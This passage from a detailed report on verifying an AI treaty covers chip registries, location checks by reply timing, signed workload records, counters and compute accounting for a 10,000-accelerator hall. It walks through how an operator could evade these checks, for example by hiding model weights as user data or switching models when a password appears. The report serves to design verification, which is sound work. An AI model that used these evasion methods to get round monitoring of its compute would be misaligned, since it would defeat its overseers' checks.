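A valid signature shows that some genuine accelerator answered, but the claim about the hall concerns 10,000 particular accelerators. If the verifier checked only that each answer came from a genuine NVIDIA chip, the operator could use one compliant accelerator to answer all 10,000 challenges. Every accelerator has its own permanent key, so the verifier can detect this by comparing certificates, which would all show the same identity.

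The verifier also needs a registry, a list that links each chip's public key to an owner and a place. In the example, it would have 10,000 entries, each with the chip's server and the date when inspectors first confirmed it. The verifier would address each challenge to one chip in the registry and accept only that chip's signature. Seven of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include a registry.

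Creating the registry would be easiest for new chips, since inspectors could record each key at the factory. Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures *How to Catch a GPU* cites, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's search for large data centers located sites housing about 15 percent of the total.

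A registered chip may also answer challenges from outside the inspected hall. Suppose the operator moves eight registered accelerators to a second building and puts eight unregistered ones in their old server. Inspectors still count 10,000 accelerators in the hall. When the verifier challenges the eight registered chips, the operator forwards the challenges to the second building, where those chips sign correct answers. The unregistered accelerators can then serve the named model from inside the inspected hall.

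An inspector in the hall could stop this by disconnecting a server from the network and sending the challenge through a cable plugged directly into it. The chips in the second building would then never receive the challenge, though the inspector would also have to look for hidden radio links. The visit would interrupt the server's work. Checking a random selection of servers would limit the disruption but would probably miss a single altered server.

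### Locating a chip by its reply time

Timing a chip's replies is one way to check its location without a visit. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared methods for checking location remotely. Satellite positioning is a poor fit because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data center's walls. The method that has attracted the most interest uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a landmark sends a message to the chip, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the landmark measures how long this takes.

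No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to make a return trip, so each millisecond of travel allows a distance of at most 150 km:

maximum distance = 150 km × (total time − shortest possible signing time), with both times in milliseconds

Suppose a reply arrives after 26 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 20 milliseconds to sign it. That leaves up to 6 milliseconds for travel in both directions, so the chip must be within 900 km of the landmark. Each landmark gives a circle like this, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

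An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that added delay therefore only widens the area in which the chip could be. A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because a chip that is where the operator says it is can reply just as slowly over a congested network as one that somebody has shipped abroad. Internet providers sometimes route domestic messages through other countries, so the landmarks also need careful placement and regular calibration.

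Variation in signing time limits the precision. If a chip takes anywhere from 20 to 25 milliseconds to sign, the verifier can't distinguish a slow signature from a longer trip, and those 5 milliseconds correspond to as much as 750 km. This may be precise enough to show that a chip is not on another continent, but not to show which of two buildings in one city it is in. Moving an accelerator 5 km from the example hall would add about 0.05 milliseconds to the round trip through optical fiber, which ordinary network delays would hide.

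Location checks of this kind are therefore better suited to export controls than to the promise about the named model. An export official wants to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still near Malaysia, but the verifier has to establish whether a chip in the operator's own country is still in the hall that inspectors have visited. The operator could hide it a few streets away.

The costs appear modest. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a government might not need to build all of its own.

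Attackers could also target the equipment at either end. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* warns that someone could imitate landmark servers inside a private data center unless the system authenticates the measurements. The method also assumes that the private key has never left the chip, but Tee and Happel argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract it. A cheap computer near the landmark could then sign quick replies while the accelerator worked somewhere else. Tee and Happel propose recognizing each accelerator by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified accelerators with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests, which don't show how well it would work on 10,000 chips of the same model.

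### Chips that do not answer

Some of the 10,000 accelerators will fail to answer on any given day because chips break, technicians replace servers, and networks go down. Confidential Computing does not guarantee a reply even from a working chip. Gu and colleagues say the system does not protect availability, since whoever controls the server can always shut it down.

A few unresponsive chips are enough to hide the named model. If 9,994 of a hall's 10,000 accelerators respond correctly, the response rate is 99.94 percent, but the six missing ones can hold a full copy. A rule that allowed even 1 percent of the hall to be unresponsive would leave 100 accelerators unchecked, enough for 12 servers that each run the model.

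The agreement would need to say what happens when a chip doesn't answer. It could give the operator a short deadline to restore the connection, after which inspectors could visit the server. If the operator reports a chip as broken, the agreement could require the operator to hand it over so that inspectors could match it to the registry and destroy it. Without such a rule, the list of chips reported as broken would grow every year, and inspectors couldn't tell which of them still worked. Because a dead chip can't sign anything, inspectors would have to identify it by serial number, seals or a hardware fingerprint.

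These rules would take a lot of work to enforce if accelerators often failed to answer for innocent reasons. If one accelerator in 1,000 failed to answer each day, somebody would have to resolve ten cases a day for the hall. The verifier might be tempted to ignore brief absences, which would let an operator cheat by keeping its absences brief.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

The closest commercial service to such a system is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which data-center owners use for free to monitor their accelerators. According to NVIDIA, the owner installs a small program on each server that reports temperature, power, use and faults to NVIDIA's cloud service. Each day, or whenever the owner asks, the program can also collect signed measurements from the accelerators. A separate NVIDIA service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or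 a fail. Monitoring works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators, but attestation is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

NVIDIA published the monitoring program's code, so outsiders can see what it collects, but publication doesn't protect the program from tampering on a dishonest operator's server. The accelerator signs the integrity measurements, so the operator can't easily forge them. NVIDIA describes no similar signature on temperature or usage readings, which pass through software on the operator's machine. The operator can also stop the program, which ends the reports from that accelerator.

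In its description of the product, NVIDIA doesn't explain how the software determines location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relayed a Reuters report that the software would time exchanges with NVIDIA's servers and would be about as precise as ordinary internet location services. Such services can usually identify a country, but can't distinguish the hall from the building next door.

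The service began as a voluntary management tool, but NVIDIA is making it compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enroll to become official NVIDIA partners. Enrollment was still optional for other customers, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the aim is to let the US Commerce Department audit which chips these companies have and where the chips are. NVIDIA also said that it would check customers' sites after delivery.

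NVIDIA said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center accelerators at the time of the announcement. That is ten times as many as in the example hall, but only about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. The requirement may raise the number quickly, but it is uncertain how firmly NVIDIA will apply it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty.

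Even full coverage would not show which models the accelerators run. All 10,000 in the hall could sign with registered keys, run approved firmware and have a confirmed location while serving the named model. Location and identity support only the first premise of the verifier's argument, that the list includes every chip the claim covers.

The US Congress has been considering whether to require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a matching bill within a week, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Industry groups objected that the technology was unproven and the requirements burdensome. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill.

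By early December, the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to keep the act in the final version. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. She writes that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

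The wording allows quite different systems. Inventory monitoring could mean regular reports from a program like Fleet Intelligence, which an operator can switch off, while a location requirement could mean timed replies signed by the chip. A treaty verifier would worry most about chips whose protected environment someone has broken and about users who send false signals. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticized the 2025 draft for not specifying how to verify the location of such chips or what to do about such users.

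The act would also cover only one side of a mutual promise, because it concerns American chips that go abroad. The US government would get information about accelerators in other countries, but those countries would get none about accelerators in the United States. A rival government may also regard the tracking itself as a threat. In the example, a registry and location checks would have to apply equally to both states, including to the chips each makes and keeps at home.

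## Signed workload records and the missing-record problem

To find out what a registered accelerator is running, the verifier needs software on the server to sign a record (also called a certificate or receipt) of each piece of work. A dishonest operator could submit a record that misdescribes the work, or submit only true records but withhold one. Researchers have built working systems that make false records hard to produce. Baker and colleagues offer only short outlines of how to detect a missing record.

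### A record that names the model

Suppose the verifier has read and approved the program that runs inside a server's confidential virtual machine. When the operator loads a model, the program copies the weights into protected memory and hashes them there. It must not hash the file on the disk and load it a minute later, because the operator controls the disk and could swap the file in between. The program then runs the model, hashes the request and the answer, and has the CPU sign everything together:

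record = Sign(k, N ‖ P ‖ h(weights) ‖ h(request) ‖ h(answer) ‖ G)

N is the verifier's nonce, P is the measurement of the approved program, h is the hash function, G is the accelerator's own signed report, and k is the CPU's private key. Because one signature covers all the parts, the operator can't take the hash of a harmless model from one record and attach it to an answer from another. The verifier looks up the weights' hash in the list of permitted models. If the hash isn't on the list, the operator has to explain why.

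Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system of this kind on a server with an Intel CPU and one H100. To get a record, someone sends the server a request that names an operation, such as answering a question, and includes the inputs and a nonce. The approved program hashes the inputs as it loads them, does the work, hashes the outputs and collects a report from the accelerator. It puts all of this into the software-writable field of the CPU's report. An enclave on the CPU checks that nobody has altered the report on the way, then signs it. The record contains only hashes of the model, the question and the answer, so it doesn't reveal them, although a verifier who guessed a short question exactly could confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

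The system also makes records of training, fine-tuning and compression. A fine-tuning or compression record holds the hashes of the input and output models, so a verifier can link the records into a chain. If one record shows that model B was fine-tuned from model A, and another shows that model C is a compressed copy of B, the verifier knows that C descends from A without seeing any of the models. The verifier needs this kind of evidence if the named model is defined by descent.

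Training records are harder to make, because the data often doesn't fit in protected memory. The program has to read examples from the operator's disk in random order, and the operator could change an example just before the program reads it. Hashing the examples one after another as they arrive would give a different result for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each example d together with its position in the dataset, and multiply the results modulo a large prime number q:

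H = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

A product is the same in any order, so H depends on which examples the program read but not on when it read them. If the operator replaces an example or puts it in the wrong position, H changes.

When serving a model, most of the overhead comes from hashing the weights, which took about 27 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available 15 GB language model.

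| Work with Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 | Time without a record | Time with a record | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering one question | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198 percent |
| A session of 50 questions | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 13 percent |
| Compressing the model | 773.8 seconds | 812.9 seconds | 5 percent |
| Fine-tuning the model | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes | 0.2 percent |

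A long session spreads the time taken by one hash over many answers. Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead of common operations below 11 percent, but their own figure for the 50-question session is 11.39 percent. They also divide by the total time including the overhead, which gives a lower percentage than dividing by the time without it. At the prototype's speed, hashing the named model's one-terabyte file would take about half an hour. A server that kept one model loaded for a week would lose 0.3 percent of its time to hashing, or less if it hashed several parts of the file at once.

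The prototype has some gaps that matter for the hall. It assumes that a model fits in one accelerator's memory, but the named model needs at least three accelerators even when compressed. Its security analysis excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping accelerators, and leaks through side effects such as timing. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a formal verification tool to confirm that the protocol's logic holds, but only under those assumptions. The biggest gap for a treaty is that the system makes a record only when someone requests one, so an operator could run the named model on the same server without creating a record.

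### Proofs that do not rely on the chip

A signed record is worthless if the operator has extracted the chip's private key. Cryptographers are working on an alternative, the proof of inference, which shows mathematically that a particular answer follows from particular weights. The verifier can check it without trusting the operator's hardware.

Full proofs are slow to produce because every elementary step of the model's arithmetic requires heavy cryptographic computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. One proof took 388.3 seconds.

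They propose a much faster method based on spot checks. The verifier starts with a commitment to the model, a single hash that fixes every weight but allows the operator to reveal some of them later and prove that they belong to it. After answering a question, the server commits in the same way to all the intermediate values that the model calculated. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from the answer back to the question, and the server reveals the values along it. At each point on the path, the verifier repeats one small calculation:

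aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the value at that point, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the committed weights, and φ is a fixed function. If the server used a substantially different model, the two sides of the equation should differ somewhere along the path.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof took about 12 milliseconds. The method could distinguish the chat version of the model from the base version, and no forged intermediate values came close to matching in about 3.5 million checks. But Anchuri and colleagues leave open whether it would catch a server that is free to invent any answer and any intermediate values. Llama-2-7B's main layers are 4,096 values wide, so if a server altered a single value in one of them, one random path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. The verifier can check more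 paths, but this makes the proofs larger.

These proofs also reveal part of the model. Each one is about 3.4 MB, and roughly half of that is weights and the data needed to check them. A rival state could collect a little more of the model with every check. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding cryptography to hide the weights, and they expect the proofs would still be much faster than existing full proofs.

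Even a flawless proof would not show that the named model is absent from the hall. Suppose a translation service in the hall runs on model A, and the operator supplies a valid proof for every answer the service sends out. The verifier then knows that model A wrote those answers, but learns nothing about whether the named model, B, is running in the next server, because nobody has asked for proofs of B's answers. If model A fits on two of a server's eight accelerators, the operator may even be able to run B on the other six. Proofs of this kind were designed for customers who want to know that they got the model they paid for and have no reason to care what else the provider is running.

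### Declaring, checking and signing every job

For the operator to have no choice about making records, the software that makes them has to be present whenever the chips work. Baker and colleagues outline a protocol that gives this task to the system software, the firmware and operating system that control everything else on the machine. Secure boot would ensure that the chips start only with an approved version. The protocol has four steps:

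1. The operator declares each job as it loads it. In a fixed format, it states whether the job is training or serving, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The code needs no separate declaration, because the system software can read it as it loads.
2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with the way data moves while the job runs.
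3. A test program checks whether the job follows the rules. In the hall, it would compare the declared weights with the named model's.
4. The system software signs a record of the job and the results of the checks.

A job that spans several chips gives the operator more ways to keep work out of the records. The operator could connect accelerators that run the approved software to accelerators that don't, which could then exchange data without recording it. A compromised CPU could also send unrecorded instructions to an accelerator that runs the approved software. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip should require a certificate, signed by the verifier, from every chip it works with. Alternatively, the main CPU's record could list the identities of all the chips, so that the verifier would notice an unauthorized or missing one. The named model needs at least three accelerators, so a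 record that covered only one of them would be of little use.

#### Testing weights without seeing them

The tests in step 3 must keep the operator's weights secret from the verifier. The tests themselves may also need to be secret, since an operator that knows them can prepare a model to pass. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to run a test. The system software could run it directly on the operator's chips. The verifier's program could run it on those chips inside a trusted execution environment, where the operator can't see it. Or the system software could sign a log of the job's data for the verifier to test later on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides guard.

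A secret test could be used to steal the model, so the operator needs to limit what the test can send out. If the result is only a pass or a fail, one test per server per day would give the verifier at most 1,250 bits a day about the hall, while the named model contains 8 trillion bits. The operator could also insist on a test program that can run a model but can't read individual weights. That restriction suits a capability test, but a test for descent has to read the weights, so the operator would want to study its code closely first.

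A descent check also needs a genuine copy of the named model for comparison. If the operator developed the model, its rival probably has no copy, and the operator could supply a decoy. The verifier could save a large set of the model's public answers before the shutdown date, then require the reference copy to reproduce them inside the trusted execution environment. This would not work for a model the public never used.

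### Weights disguised as other data

Nobody has solved step 2 of the protocol. Suppose a server runs a permitted translation model of 200 GB. The operator declares those weights correctly and declares the other 1,336 GB of the server's accelerator memory as space for users' conversations, but 1,000 GB of that space holds the named model. The system software hashes the 200 GB, finds the hash on the permitted list and signs the record, even though the record lists the named model as users' conversations.

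To use the hidden weights, the program has to multiply by them, and this leaves clues. Software normally reads a user's data only while serving that user, but this program would read the hidden terabyte repeatedly for many different users, without ever changing it. A legitimate program can look similar if all its users share a large reference database.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to examine the data itself. The verifier could measure how often different patterns occur and compare the result with ordinary text or images. It could ask the operator to show where a random sample of the data came from, such as a public dataset. It could also have an AI model inspect the data, or test how well an existing model predicts it. An operator that knows about these checks can evade them, for instance by encoding the weights so that their statistics resemble those of text. Tracing the data's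 origin can also fail, because whoever created a public dataset could have hidden a message in it.

Restricting the code may be more promising. Baker and colleagues work this out for training, where the verifier could require every change to the weights to take this form:

Wₙₑₓₜ = W + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

W is the current set of weights, and g₁ to gᵢ are the gradients, the corrections that training has calculated so far. The function u combines the gradients and has to be short; Baker and colleagues suggest a limit of 10,000 characters of code. Each part of the program would run in isolation and see only the data it needs. This would stop an operator from copying a finished model out of the "training data" and presenting it as the result of training. The operator would have to smuggle the model through the code that calculates answers, so the verifier could concentrate on that code.

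A comparable rule for serving might require each answer to come only from the declared weights and one user's data, with no access to the rest of the memory. Serving software gets much of its speed from handling many users' data together, so the rule could slow it down. Baker and colleagues anticipate this kind of conflict and suggest that operators may have to submit two versions of a program, one easy to check and one fast, so that the verifier can confirm that their outputs are similar enough.

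Code can also hide a switch that runs the permitted model for most requests and the named model for any request containing a password. Baker and colleagues consider a similar trick, in which code swaps in a safer model whenever a question is about safety. They think this is easier to catch than hidden switches in general, because the verifier only has to find switches that the operator uses often, and it can look for those by rerunning a sample of real requests. If 0.2 percent of requests contained the password, a random sample of 1,000 would have about an 86 percent chance of including at least one. But a small hacking team's requests could make up well under 0.2 percent of the traffic on a very large public service.

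An agreement could make disguises harder with a cruder rule, such as a limit of 400 GB per server on anything other than declared weights. Neither the named model nor its 500 GB compressed version would fit in that space. The operator could still split the compressed version across two servers, so the records would also have to show which servers exchange data. The limit would also deprive services that handle very long conversations of memory they need.

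Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that the verifier can analyze them again once methods have improved, and perhaps recognize disguises it missed. This wouldn't stop an operator that needs the named model for only a few weeks, but it might deter one that expects to stay in the agreement for years.

### How a missing record could show up

Even perfect checks apply only to the jobs that the system software sees. The operator could delete a record, or restart the machine with software that makes no records. Baker and colleagues propose several remedies, which work best together because they detect different things.

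#### A count of records

The chip could count the records it makes and store the count in memory whose value can only increase. Burning tiny fuses on the chip is one way to do this, since nobody can restore a burnt fuse. The verifier sends a nonce, and the approved software returns the count with a signature. If the count has risen by 40 since the last visit and the operator hands over 39 records for that period, one is missing.

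The count has to include records that the software has started but not finished. Otherwise, the operator could cut the power just before a job ended and leave no record of it. The counter must also be large enough never to run out. A server handling 200 conversations at once, with one answer a minute in each, would produce 288,000 answers a day, so a counter based on fuses would suit one record per job much better than one per answer.

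This remedy catches an operator that deletes or withholds a record, but it assumes that the approved software was in control the whole time. If the operator starts the machine with other software, the workloads it runs do not increase the count.

#### Memory that never loses power

A verifier can detect restarts because restarting a machine normally clears its working memory. When the server starts, the verifier sends it a random password, encrypted so that only the approved software can read it. The software stores the password only in working memory. If it can still return the password a month later, the machine has been running the same software for that whole month. Alternatively, the software can log the time since the last start-up.

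A lost password means that the server restarted, and restarting is the usual way to change the software. The method assumes that the operator can't read the password out of the memory and put it back after a restart, and that nobody can replace the approved software while the machine is running. Its main weakness is that every power failure and repair looks the same as an attempt to cheat. In Baker and colleagues' version, the chip keeps the records themselves in this memory, so a restart would erase them too, and the verifier would want frequent copies.

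#### A clock for unapproved time

Baker and colleagues also mention a hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero every 2.4 seconds, but a 64-bit counter would last more than 300 years.

The counter would show how long the chip ran without approved software, so the verifier could distinguish a ten-minute repair from a whole night. The operator would gain nothing by slowing the chip to lower the count, because fewer cycles also mean less work. But the counter wouldn't show when the chip ran without approved software or what it did during that time. It would have to be part of the chip's circuits, so it would be hard to add to the 10,000 accelerators already in the hall.

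"Properly signed" also has to mean more than signed by NVIDIA. An H100 switched to ordinary mode still runs NVIDIA-signed firmware, so a counter that accepted any such firmware would not advance while the operator served the named model in that mode. The counter would have to count all time outside the exact configuration that the verifier has approved.

Manufacturers could also try to prevent the problem with a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to switch off. Baker and colleagues note that earlier attempts by hardware vendors left exploitable flaws. They also propose checking that the recorded work accounts for the chips' full computing capacity, and issuing licences that lapse unless the operator hands over its records. Petrie and colleagues propose that a separate guarantee processor sign the records.

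### One server's January

Suppose the operator hands over the following records for one of the 1,250 servers. The system software also signs records of idle time, so the records should cover all 744 hours of January.

| Record | Start | End | Hours | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 January, 00:00 | 9 January, 12:00 | 204 | Translation, permitted model |
| 82 | 9 January, 12:00 | 14 January, 12:00 | 120 | Climate simulation |
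| 83 | 14 January, 12:00 | 19 January, 22:00 | 130 | Translation, permitted model |
| None | 19 January, 22:00 | 20 January, 04:00 | 6 | |
| 84 | 20 January, 04:00 | 27 January, 04:00 | 168 | Fine-tuning a hospital's model |
| 85 | 27 January, 04:00 | 1 February, 00:00 | 116 | Idle |

The recorded hours add up to 738, which leaves six hours unexplained. Record 84 directly follows record 83, so a verifier that checked only for missing numbers in the operator's list would overlook the gap.

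The times are useful only if the operator can't set the server's clock. Otherwise, the operator could move the clock forward at 22:00, get a record that appears to run until 04:00, and then restart with other software. The verifier can guard against this by sending a new random number every few minutes for the software to include in the record. The software can't include a number before the verifier has sent it, so record 83 would contain no numbers from after 22:00.

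On 1 February, the verifier asks the server for its other readings. The count of records stood at 80 when January began, and the verifier sent a new password at midnight on 1 January. What it can conclude about the six hours depends on the combination of readings:

| Records made in January | Password still in memory | Time without approved software | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | None | The approved software recorded a job during the gap, and the operator is withholding that record and has renumbered the two after it |
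| 5 | No | None | The server was switched off |
| 5 | No | 5 hours 50 minutes | Other software controlled the chips for almost the whole gap |
| 5 | Yes | None | The readings conflict, so the software is faulty or someone has forged a reading |

The renumbering in the top row would work only if the software didn't sign the numbers. If the signature covers the number, the operator can't change it, and a missing record would leave a visible gap in the sequence.

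A chip without power can't run a model, so if a record is missing because the server was off, the verifier can accept the gap once the operator has produced a repair log or a broken part. If the operator is withholding a record, the verifier can demand it, and a refusal would be strong grounds for suspicion.

The reading of 5 hours 50 minutes is the most worrying. The named model loads in less than two minutes, so this server could have provided about 1,160 hours of conversation (200 conversations at once for 5.8 hours). A technician running a long memory test with the manufacturer's tools would have produced the same reading. The restart erased the accelerators' memory, so an inspector in February couldn't tell which had happened. The verifier could conclude that the records support the operator's claim for 738 hours and leave it unproven for the other six, but not that the named model ran.

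An allowance for gaps that looks small for one server can be large for the whole hall, as with chips that fail to answer. If every server could go unrecorded for six hours a month, the total would be 7,500 server-hours, as much as ten servers provide in a full month. The operator could stagger the gaps so that ten servers were always reported as under repair, and use those ten to serve the named model to 2,000 people at a time. Each server would still be within its allowance. The verifier would have to limit the total for the whole hall and look for gaps that follow one another from server to server. A clock for unapproved time would make this limit easier for the operator to meet, because hours when the chips could be shown to be off would not need to count.

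## Usage meters and run licences

In the January example, the records left six hours of one server's time unexplained. A usage meter, a counter in the chip's circuits that goes up as the chip works, could help explain those hours. If the meters showed that the server's accelerators did almost no arithmetic during that time, the accelerators can't have served the named model, whatever software controlled them. If the accelerators were busy, the verifier still wouldn't know what they were computing. A run licence goes further by making the chip stop or slow down once it has done a permitted amount of work.

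### What a meter can count

The most obvious thing to count is arithmetic. To produce one fragment of text, called a token, the chip multiplies each weight it uses by another number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, which gives a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 2 × active weights × tokens

A model's active weights (or active parameters) are the ones it uses for a given token. The named model would need about 2 trillion operations per token if it used all of its trillion weights, but only about 100 billion operations if it used 50 billion weights.

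The rule is approximate. It leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier ones, which grows as a conversation gets longer. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so a service that summarizes long documents does most of its arithmetic on its input. Some serving software also predicts several tokens ahead and discards the wrong predictions, which adds operations without adding output.

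For the example hall, suppose the named model uses 50 billion weights per token and each server writes 5,000 tokens a second, or 25 a second in each of 200 conversations. The table applies these figures to some of the quantities that O'Gara and colleagues list as candidates for metering.

| Quantity | What it mostly reflects | Reading for one server with the named model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | Multiplying by weights | About 500 trillion a second |
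| Memory traffic | Fetching weights | About 25 TB a second |
| Traffic between accelerators | Work that spans several chips | Steady, because the model doesn't fit on one chip |
| Traffic to and from the CPU | Loading a model, passing text | 1 TB during loading, then about 20 KB of text a second, plus instructions |
| Clock cycles | Time that the chip is active | The same as for other work |
| Energy | How hard the chip works | Similar to other heavy work |

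The memory figure is high because the 200 conversations together need nearly all the weights, so the server has to read the whole terabyte 25 times a second.

An operator could evade a meter that covers only one kind of arithmetic. Accelerators have separate circuits for whole numbers and for numbers with a fractional part, so the operator could convert the named model to use circuits the meter doesn't cover. James Petrie, whose licensing designs O'Gara and colleagues discuss, prefers to count clock cycles. These are fairly easy to track, hard to tamper with, and give a reasonable idea of how much arithmetic the chip could have done. Counting several quantities would make tampering harder, since the operator would have to falsify all of them consistently.

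### Quiet chips and busy chips

Suppose the accelerators in one server performed 1,000 trillion operations during the six missing hours. At 100 billion operations per token, that is enough for only 10,000 tokens, or two seconds of normal service. The verifier could conclude that the server did not provide a useful service with the named model. Encrypting the weights or renaming the file would not reduce the count, because the chip would still have to do the multiplications. A distilled model with 5 billion weights could produce more text with the same number of operations, but still only about 100,000 tokens.

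A high reading is much weaker evidence, because many kinds of work produce the same total. A reading of 500 trillion operations a second would fit the named model, but it would also fit a permitted model with 50 billion weights running at the same speed, or one with 25 billion weights running at twice the speed.

Comparing several meters would narrow the possibilities. A permitted model with 50 billion one-byte weights takes up only 50 GB, so with 200 conversations at once it would read 1.25 TB a second from memory, compared with 25 TB a second for the named model. But an operator could declare that the permitted model handles only ten conversations at a time. The permitted model would then need 20 times as many passes over its weights to write the same amount of text, and both its operations and its memory traffic would match the named model's.

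Meters are better at identifying the kind of work than the particular model. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using readings such as power, network traffic and memory use. Those tests were in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator that disguises its work. Even at 95 percent accuracy, one pass over the hall's 1,250 servers would misclassify about 62 of them.

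### Why today's counters are not enough

The H100's counters track operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and the traffic on its links to other accelerators and to the CPU. Programmers use counters like these to find out why their software is slow, so they need to start, stop and clear them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a meter for governance must not let its user start, stop or clear it.

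An operator with administrator rights could run the named model and reset the counters before the verifier reads them, or alter the software that reads them so that the verifier receives a lower number. The accelerator's signed report would not reveal either form of tampering, because it covers firmware and settings but not work done since start-up. Ansari thinks adapting the existing counters is the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the weakest against a hostile operator.

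A secure meter would have to send its readings to the part of the chip that signs them, without going through the operator's software. It would also have to keep its count when the power goes off. This is hard because the count of arithmetic operations changes trillions of times a second, while flash memory, which holds data without power, is slow to write and wears out.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying the count to flash at intervals, such as once an hour. An operator could then run the named model for 59 minutes and cut the power just before each copy. One defense is a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the count when the power fails. A chip without one could instead add a fixed amount to the count every time it starts. If it added a full hour's worth, the operator would gain nothing by cutting the power, but after every repair an honest operator would have to explain up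 to an hour of recorded work that never happened.

The count could also come from the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose to seal in one enclosure with the accelerator. Engineers could protect a single enclosure more easily than meters scattered across a large chip. However, all the accelerator's traffic would have to pass through this processor, and Ansari notes that published work has not yet addressed how much that would slow the accelerator.

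### Making the hours add up

Compute accounting compares the work the chips could have done with the work the records account for. In the ideal case described by Baker and colleagues, the declared uses add up to 100 percent of the computing. For the example hall, that means all 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month.

If the records cover 99 percent of the chip-hours, the unrecorded 1 percent is 72,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 100 accelerators running all month. That is enough accelerators to fill 12 servers of eight. If each server generated 5,000 tokens a second, the 12 together could produce about 5.2 billion tokens a day, enough for 5 million answers of 1,000 tokens.

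| Share of chip-hours recorded | Unexplained chip-hours | Equivalent number of chips running all month | What they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 72,000 | 100 | 12 full servers, about 5.2 billion tokens a day |
| 99.9 percent | 7,200 | 10 | One full server, about 430 million tokens a day |
| 99.92 percent | 5,760 | 8 | One full server, about 430 million tokens a day |
| 99.95 percent | 3,600 | 5 | One copy compressed to half a byte per weight |
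| 99.98 percent | 1,440 | 2 | No complete copy |

The gap has to be smaller than 0.08 percent to leave less than one full server's worth of time, and smaller than 0.03 percent to rule out a compressed copy running all month on three accelerators.

The operator can also choose how to distribute the missing time. A gap of 5,760 chip-hours could be one server running all month, 12 servers running for 60 hours, or the whole hall running for about 35 minutes. Each would produce about 13 billion tokens. Accounting limits the total hidden work, but a state that wanted the named model for one urgent operation could use the whole allowance in an afternoon.

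#### Work that takes longer on paper

Even if the records cover every hour, an operator can hide work by overstating how long its declared jobs took. If every job in the hall could finish in 95 percent of its declared time, the remaining 5 percent would be 360,000 chip-hours, equal to a month's use of 500 accelerators, or about 62 servers.

To detect this, the verifier has to know how long a job should take. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the operator ran it efficiently and calculating how many chip-hours it needed:

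chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilization)

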